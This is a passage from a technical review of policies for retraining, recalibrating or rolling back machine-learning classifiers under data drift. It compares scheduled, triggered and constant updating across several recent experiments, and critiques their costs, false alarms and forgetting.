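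Gradual drift requires more updates, and the number grows in proportion to the length of the stream. If the distribution can move by up to $\gamma$ at every step, measured by total variation distance (the largest change in the probability of any event), the guarantee requires roughly $T\gamma^{1/3}$ updates. For $\gamma$ of one in a million, that is about one update every 100 steps, or 10,000 over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Also, no rule based on losses alone can be near-optimal in every environment. When two updates are allowed, any rule that lacks prior knowledge of the model class can do far worse than one that has it.

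### Choosing between several actions

A model can often be corrected with less work than a full retrain. After a label shift, for example, only the model's probabilities are wrong. *Recalibration* corrects them by mapping the model's scores to new probabilities without changing their order. This requires some labels but no retraining of the network.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested a rule of this kind on 1.35 million loans. It does nothing when the inputs have drifted little. After moderate drift, it recalibrates the model if the predicted probabilities are poor. After severe drift, it retrains the model, and also recalibrates it if it is measurably failing. Recalibration costs 1 unit and retraining costs 5. A selected version of the rule cost about 73% less than retraining every year, with a modest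 loss in the model's ability to rank borrowers by risk. But Rahman and Tabassum chose that version's thresholds on the same nine years they used to evaluate it.

The order of the checks is also questionable. The rule checks for input drift first, so it does nothing about a tightened specification, even if the labels show that the model is failing. It also retrains after severe but harmless drift.

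Lamaakal and colleagues use a wider choice of actions in their drift-to-action controller, with these costs:

| Action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Ask for labels | 0.05 each |
| Recalibrate | 0.2 |
| Hand cases to a person | 0.3 |
| Adapt to recent inputs without labels | 1 |
| Roll back to an earlier, validated model | 1.5 |
| Retrain | 12 |

Rolling back makes sense when the last update caused the damage or when old conditions have returned. The operator can also ask for labels to get more information before committing to an option with a greater downside, such as the day of waiting in the earlier example.

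The controller estimates the probabilities $b(d)$ of four states: no drift, covariate shift, concept shift, and drift in one subgroup. It then picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_d b(d)\,G(d,a)-\lambda c(a),$$

where $G(d,a)$ is the expected benefit of action $a$ in state $d$, $c(a)$ is the cost and $\lambda$ sets how much costs matter. Suppose $\lambda=1$ and retraining is worth 5 after a covariate shift and 20 after a concept shift. If the probabilities are 70% and 20%, the expected benefit is 7.5, which is less than the cost of 12. If they are 20% and 70%, it is 15, and retraining is worthwhile. The benefits can come from past experience or from simulated drift, so the choice is only as good as that table.

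A safety check limits the controller's choice of action. The controller labels a random sample of recent cases and computes an upper bound on the current error rate. While the bound is below a limit (20% in the experiments), the controller may choose among the actions that need fewer resources. Otherwise, it hands cases to people and schedules a rollback or a retrain.

On a stream of tissue images from different hospitals, the deployed error rate never exceeded the limit with this check, but exceeded it at 7 steps without it. Recovery after a shift took 62 steps instead of 98, while the total cost rose from 18.7 to 24.6. On DomainNet, a set of pictures in different styles, the check reduced violations from 11 to 1. However, the error rate counts only cases the model decides itself, so a controller that hands over most of the difficult cases will look safe, and the main results do not give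 the share handed over.

These totals may also understate the cost of the labels for the check. By the paper's formula, if the model gets 10% of the sample wrong, the first check needs about 880 labels to bring the bound below 20%. At 0.05 units each, those labels would cost 44 units, more than the reported total for the whole hospital stream. Presumably, either that total leaves them out or the experiments used a tighter bound. At four labels an hour, the factory's inspector would need 220 hours to supply 880 labels.

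## Triggered, scheduled and constant updating compared

A factory could skip the cost calculations and retrain its classifier every Sunday night, or update it after every labelled housing. A trigger is worth the extra effort only if it works better than both. Recent experiments comparing these approaches have produced conflicting results.

### A schedule against two triggers

Dasari compared four policies in 3,933 runs of a linear classifier: never retrain, retrain at fixed intervals, retrain when the average error over the last 200 examples exceeds a limit, and retrain when ADWIN detects a change in the error rate. Each stream was limited to 5, 10 or 20 retrains. In the main experiments, between 11 and 520 examples arrived while a new model was being trained and deployed, and in extra experiments up to 2,050 did. The old model stayed in use during this delay, and no other retrain could start.

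The data were synthetic streams of 10,000 examples, with drift starting at the 5,000th, and streams of 50,000 network connections and 50,000 consumer loans. Between retrains, the model either stayed frozen or took a small gradient step after every example. The table shows percentage accuracy after the drift began.

| Data and mode | Never retrain | Schedule | Error limit | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
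| Synthetic, per-example steps | 77.4 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| Network, per-example steps | 96.0 | 95.7 | 96.2 | 96.1 |
| Loans, per-example steps | 71.5 | 70.2 | 71.3 | 70.4 |
| Synthetic, frozen | 50.5 | 65.8 | 61.1 | 58.1 |
| Network, frozen | 28.7 | 84.4 | 75.8 | 71.2 |
| Loans, frozen | 48.9 | 70.4 | 66.7 | 69.2 |

When the model learned from every example, the retraining policy made almost no difference. None of the 54 comparisons between policies met Dasari's threshold for practical significance, which was a difference greater than both 2 percentage points and half a standard deviation. Even under the "never retrain" policy, the model was updating constantly. On the loan data, adding scheduled retrains to the per-example steps lowered accuracy slightly. Dasari attributes this to the full retrains, which used a small buffer of recent data and made the model briefly lose accumulated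 knowledge.

With a frozen model, 44 of the 54 comparisons were practically significant. The synthetic results depend on the type of drift.

| Drift (frozen model) | Never retrain | Schedule | Error limit | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 48.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 | 61.4 |
| Gradual | 50.1 | 71.2 | 61.4 | 55.2 |
| Recurring | 52.5 | 56.0 | 60.1 | 57.8 |

The schedule's leads of 8.6 to 16 points under abrupt and gradual drift remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The error limit's 4-point lead over the schedule under recurring drift was not significant after the correction (p = 0.14). The schedule also did better on the real datasets, but each was tested with only three stream configurations. The frozen network model's accuracy of 28.7% is far worse than guessing between two classes, so the drift that Dasari injected probably reversed many of the labels.

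### Why the triggers lost

The error limit wasted its retrains on noise. At the shortest main delay, it triggered an average of 11.7 retrains before the drift and none after it. The three retrain budgets also average 11.7, so it must have used essentially all of its retrains before the drift began.

The limit was 27%, and the normal error rate was about 23.8%. In a window of 200 examples, chance alone gives the measured rate a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so roughly one window in eight exceeds the limit even without drift. A limit three standard deviations above normal, about 33%, would still catch an abrupt drift that raised the frozen model's error to about 51%. Dasari's result is therefore stronger evidence about this limit than about error triggers in general.

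Longer delays support this reading. Under abrupt drift, increasing the delay from 11 to 520 examples raised accuracy with the error-limit trigger from 49.3% to 71.7%, because retrains already in progress blocked many false triggers and left some of the budget for later. The delay acted as an accidental cooldown, and the trigger did about as well as the schedule, which scored about 70% at the same delay. Budget rules such as RCCDA limit retraining by design.

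ADWIN, by contrast, raised too few alarms. With a window capped at 500 examples, its basic condition requires the error rate to rise by 23 percentage points, and the abrupt drift raised it by only about 27. On some streams it raised no alarms. Under gradual drift it used only 30% of its budget. At the longest main delay it used 23% on average, partly because retrains in progress blocked some of its few alarms.

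Delay can also make a schedule skip some of its planned retrains. With 20 retrains planned, the interval was 500 examples, so a delay of 520 examples made the schedule skip every other retrain. This reduced accuracy only slightly under abrupt or gradual drift.

The schedule's poor result under recurring drift may be partly due to the intervals tested. The concept switched every 1,000 examples, and the schedule's intervals were 500, 1,000 and 2,000. If the schedule counts from the start of the stream, then at the two longer intervals, every retrain after the drift begins coincides with a switch, so the new model learns the concept that has just ended. An interval of 700 examples might have done better.

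When the model took per-example steps, ADWIN triggered only about one retrain per stream under abrupt or gradual drift. The steps reduced the errors before ADWIN could detect a change, much as ordinary learning kept the external monitors tested by Minato and colleagues from detecting drift. The missed alarms did no harm here because the model had already adapted.

These results come from a linear model that receives every label immediately. A deep network may not adapt as easily from single examples, and the factory's classifier could take only four labelled steps an hour. Dasari's per-example steps also did not count against the budget, but an operator who has to validate each new version would need to count them.

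### Adding resets to a model that keeps learning

In *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, Vaquet and Hinder (2026) asked whether a constantly learning model also needs a drift detector. They generated 500 streams from each of four synthetic sources. Each stream had 1,000 examples and one abrupt drift near the middle. Three kinds of classifier learned from every example, and each alarm from a detector reset the classifier completely.

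Resets clearly helped on the source with the most severe drift, where the labels flipped. On a source with mild drift, even a perfect detector that always reset the model at the right moment did about as well as no detector. False alarms were associated with higher error in 26 of the 36 combinations of source, classifier and detector, and with lower error in two. That correlation may overstate the harm from false alarms, because a detector that monitors errors tends to raise more of them on streams where the classifier already makes more errors.

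A reset erases everything, but *AdaptLSTM* (2026) tested a smaller update, a single training step, on a neural network that forecasts the workload of cloud servers. Updating at all 300 steps gave the lowest average error, about 0.164, compared with 0.177 for a static model. The paper's own trigger made about 42 updates, and its error was between those two. A schedule of one update every five steps matched the trigger's error with 60 updates. The drift detectors ADWIN, DDM and Page–Hinkley did no better than the static model.

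### OCLADS: triggering delivery to a device

Marinova, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Online Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection in IoT under Data Distribution Shifts*, describe OCLADS, which splits the work between a small device and a server. The device classifies images as normal or anomalous and sends the most suspicious ones to the server. The server trains its copy of the model on them with replay, using true labels. After each batch it decides whether to send the improved model back, as follows:

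1. Train a one-class classifier on images from older batches. It gives every image a score for how typical it looks.
2. Score the images from the previous batch and the current one.
3. Compare the cumulative distributions of the two sets of scores, $F_{i-1}$ and $F_i$, by computing $T=\int (F_{i-1}(z)-F_i(z))^2\,dz$.
4. Run a permutation test to get a p-value for $T$.
5. If the p-value is at most 0.05, send the current model to the device.

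The experiments turned two standard image datasets into anomaly-detection tasks. In CIFAR-10, for example, cats were the anomalies and made up 7% of the images. At random moments, the images shifted to include noise, fog, frost or changed brightness, which lasted until the next shift.

Marinova and colleagues compared OCLADS with four other policies: sending the model after every batch, sending it as often as OCLADS but at random times, sending it exactly when a shift occurs, and never sending it. They scored each policy by average F1 on the incoming batches. Sending after every batch scored best on both datasets, and never sending scored worst. OCLADS came close to the best score with less than a tenth as many deliveries, and it clearly beat random timing. Sending exactly when a shift occurs scored about the same as OCLADS with even fewer deliveries. The comparison doesn't include a regular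 schedule, such as one delivery every ten batches, which would have been a stronger baseline than random timing.

### Why half the alarms were false

On CIFAR-10, 54 of the 755 batches contained a shift. OCLADS detected 39 of these shifts and raised 35 false alarms, for a total of 74 deliveries. The false-alarm rate across the 701 batches without a shift was therefore 5.0%, which is the rate the test is designed to give. But false alarms caused 35 of the 74 deliveries, or 47%.

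Both figures are correct because shifts are rare, which is also why a single alarm was weak evidence in the last section. On the other dataset, SVHN, 47 of 98 alarms were false. If only one batch in 1,000 had a shift and the test were otherwise the same, it would raise about 50 false alarms for every shift, and about 99% of its alarms would be false. A factory whose process is stable for months is closer to the one-in-1,000 case than to the experiment.

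Although nothing had shifted, these false alarms probably did some good. The server trains on every batch whether or not it sends the model, so a delivery after a false alarm still gives the device a better-trained version. The test also compares each batch only with the one before, so if it misses a shift, it won't find that shift later, but the next false alarm will still update the device. False alarms came once every 22 batches on average, so they served as a rough backup schedule for updates.

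For the same reason, OCLADS says little about whether skipping updates prevents forgetting. Its gate saves radio transmissions, not training steps.

### Retrain, alert or roll back

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tests a more cautious system called RAR, which retrains only if a detector has raised an alarm, enough labels have arrived and accuracy has fallen by about 5 points. If the detector raises an alarm but another condition isn't met, RAR alerts a person. A new model handles 20% of the cases before it handles all of them, an approach called a *canary deployment*. RAR restores the old model if the new one does worse or the inputs look corrupted.

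The experiment compared RAR with six other policies on 13 streams, using a decision tree and labels that arrived 800 examples late. The table shows correct predictions minus penalties for retrains, alerts and rollbacks, as a percentage of each stream's length. These figures assume that a retrain is as bad as one wrong prediction.

| Stream | Never retrain | Every 2,700 examples | ADWIN | RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
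| Insect sensors, abrupt drift | 48.3 | 54.6 | 52.6 | 53.4 |
| Insect sensors, recurring drift | 17.4 | 54.3 | 48.7 | 44.4 |
| Weather, injected recurring drift | 60.6 | 61.6 | 62.2 | 60.5 |
| Electricity, injected abrupt drift | 54.5 | 71.4 | 68.6 | 65.9 |
| Forest cover types | 40.8 | 67.5 | 69.1 | 64.1 |
| Flight delays | 53.7 | 60.2 | 61.4 | 56.0 |

At this setting, either scheduled retraining or plain ADWIN retraining did best on every stream, each on about half of them. On one stream without drift, ADWIN never fired and so tied with doing nothing. RAR was never the best policy. Much of its shortfall came from the canary trial, which often rejected models that would have helped. Removing the trial, which also disables rollbacks, improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams.

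However, one wrong prediction is a very low estimate of what a retrain costs. When the cost rises to 200 wrong predictions, the schedule falls from the best average rank to the second worst, although the differences in rank between policies are no longer significant at that point. On four streams, RAR beats never retraining, ADWIN retraining and the schedule over a range of costs, the narrowest of which is 237 to 961 wrong predictions. In the factory example from the last section, a retrain costs 200 and a wrong verdict 0.25, so a retrain costs as much as 800 wrong verdicts, which is inside all four ranges. The comparison favours RAR somewhat, because anyone with retraining costs that high would schedule retrains more than 2,700 examples apart.

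RAR's caution did reduce early retraining. On the electricity stream with an injected abrupt drift, it retrained twice per run before the drift, while ADWIN alone retrained 17 times. Some of those 17 retrains may have been responses to real changes in electricity prices.

Rollback did not help in the test that Sadeghian and colleagues designed for it, a stream with subtly corrupted inputs. RAR rolled back on most runs, but it ended with about 26,000 fewer points than ADWIN retraining, a gap of nearly 5% of the stream. The corruption lasted until the end, so a model that learned from corrupted inputs was well suited to the rest of the stream. Temporary corruption, such as a smeared lens that someone cleans the next day, would be a better test of rollback.

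The factory couldn't run RAR at these settings because one cycle needs about 1,890 labels for training and 900 for the canary, which would take the inspector 29 days to produce.

### A retraining policy that learns from experience

*Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (Valli V and Ji, 2026) replaces the fixed trigger with a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that learns which action earns the most reward in each situation. After every batch of 200 flights, the bandit either waits or updates a linear model that predicts late arrivals. Its reward rises with the model's F1 score and falls with each update and the time that update takes.

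Valli V and Ji report that, on 120,000 flights, the learned policy reached an F1 score of 0.207 with about nine updates. Updating every ten batches scored 0.172, and updating when drift crossed a threshold scored 0.155 with even more updates. They also report that the learned policy beat a schedule with the same number of updates.

The underlying model hardly works. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, and the model's was between 50.0% and 50.9% under every updating policy, with the highest figure coming from scheduled updates every ten batches. About 17.5% of the flights were late, so calling every flight late would give an F1 score of 0.298, higher than under any of the policies.

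The test with delayed labels has the same problem. As the delay grew from zero to ten batches, the policy kept making eight or nine updates, and F1 rose from 0.206 to 0.223. Late labels shouldn't improve a model, so the rise is probably noise. Valli V and Ji reasonably present the stable number of updates as robustness, but the experiment can't show that those updates came at useful moments.

A learned trigger depends on its reward as much as a statistical trigger depends on its threshold. In one case, when the reward used accuracy instead of F1, the policy made 169 updates instead of eight and had a lower F1 score.

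### Where the results disagree

The results differ most on early false alarms, which severely harmed retraining triggered by an error limit in Dasari's experiments but hardly affected ADWIN retraining in those of Sadeghian and colleagues. Dasari capped the number of retrains, so five false alarms could leave the model unable to update for the rest of the stream, whereas Sadeghian and colleagues set no cap and applied a small penalty to each retrain.

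On recurring drift, Dasari's schedule did worse than both triggers. Sadeghian and colleagues conclude that frequent scheduled retraining tracks returning concepts best, but their own results are mixed. Their schedule did best by a wide margin on the insect data, where conditions changed continually, but did worse than ADWIN on the weather data, where the concept reversed every 2,253 examples and each scheduled retrain used up to 2,700 examples. A schedule seems to fail when its interval fits badly with the period of the drift, which would explain both sets of results.

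Timing updates well matters more when the data change suddenly. In the OCLADS experiments, the data shifted abruptly every 14 batches on average, and triggered updates clearly beat randomly timed ones. Böther et al. (2023), in *Modyn*, tested deep networks on school yearbook portraits, which change slowly over the decades. Retraining every year took 75 updates and gave 93.1% accuracy. A drift trigger that adjusted its own threshold reached 92.7% with 14 updates. Retraining every five years, which must have taken about 15 updates, reached 92.4%, so a slower schedule did almost as well as the trigger.

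Katalay, Dimandja and Masakuna (2025), in *A Multi-Criteria Automated MLOps Pipeline for Cost-Effective Cloud-Based Classifier Retraining*, report a similar reduction in retraining. Their trigger reached 75% accuracy with an average of 1.4 retrains, the same accuracy as a schedule with three. They did not test a schedule with one or two retrains, which might have done as well.

Frequent updating also scores well on some popular test streams for a reason unrelated to drift. Gower-Winter and colleagues found that repeating the last label gives 84.8% accuracy on the electricity data and 91.4% on the forest data, because neighbouring examples tend to share a label. A naive Bayes classifier with ADWIN reached 82.3% and 71.4%. On such data, almost any policy that retrains often will look good, whether or not it detects drift. This effect would appear in the factory only if defects came in long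 runs.

### Which experiments measured forgetting

Most of these experiments tested models only on current data, so they don't show what the models forgot when they were updated. This applies to Dasari, OCLADS, Vaquet and Hinder, Sadeghian and colleagues, Valli V and Ji, and Katalay and colleagues. Dasari's remark about small buffers explains a drop in accuracy on current data, but Dasari did not measure forgetting.

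Böther et al. tested their yearly models on other periods and found that those trained on newer portraits did badly on some older ones. But they compared the triggers only by the accuracy of the model in use at the time, and left a measure of retained knowledge to future work.

*EviRec* (2026) measured forgetting in a system that recommends places to visit and updates once a month, by testing it on fixed queries from earlier months. On average, later versions kept 99.9% of the ranking score that the system had just after learning each month, and 98.6% for stable returning users. Compared with a frozen copy, the updates improved recommendations of new places by 3.8% and of familiar ones by 3.1%. A monthly schedule can therefore cause little forgetting, at least in this system, but the test did not compare it with triggered or constant updates.

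*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) measured forgetting at different update frequencies. Very frequent updates made forgetting highly unstable because the mix of data the model was effectively training on changed rapidly. Very infrequent updates also caused large shifts in that mix. The best frequency was in between, which suggests that a gate can also block too many updates.
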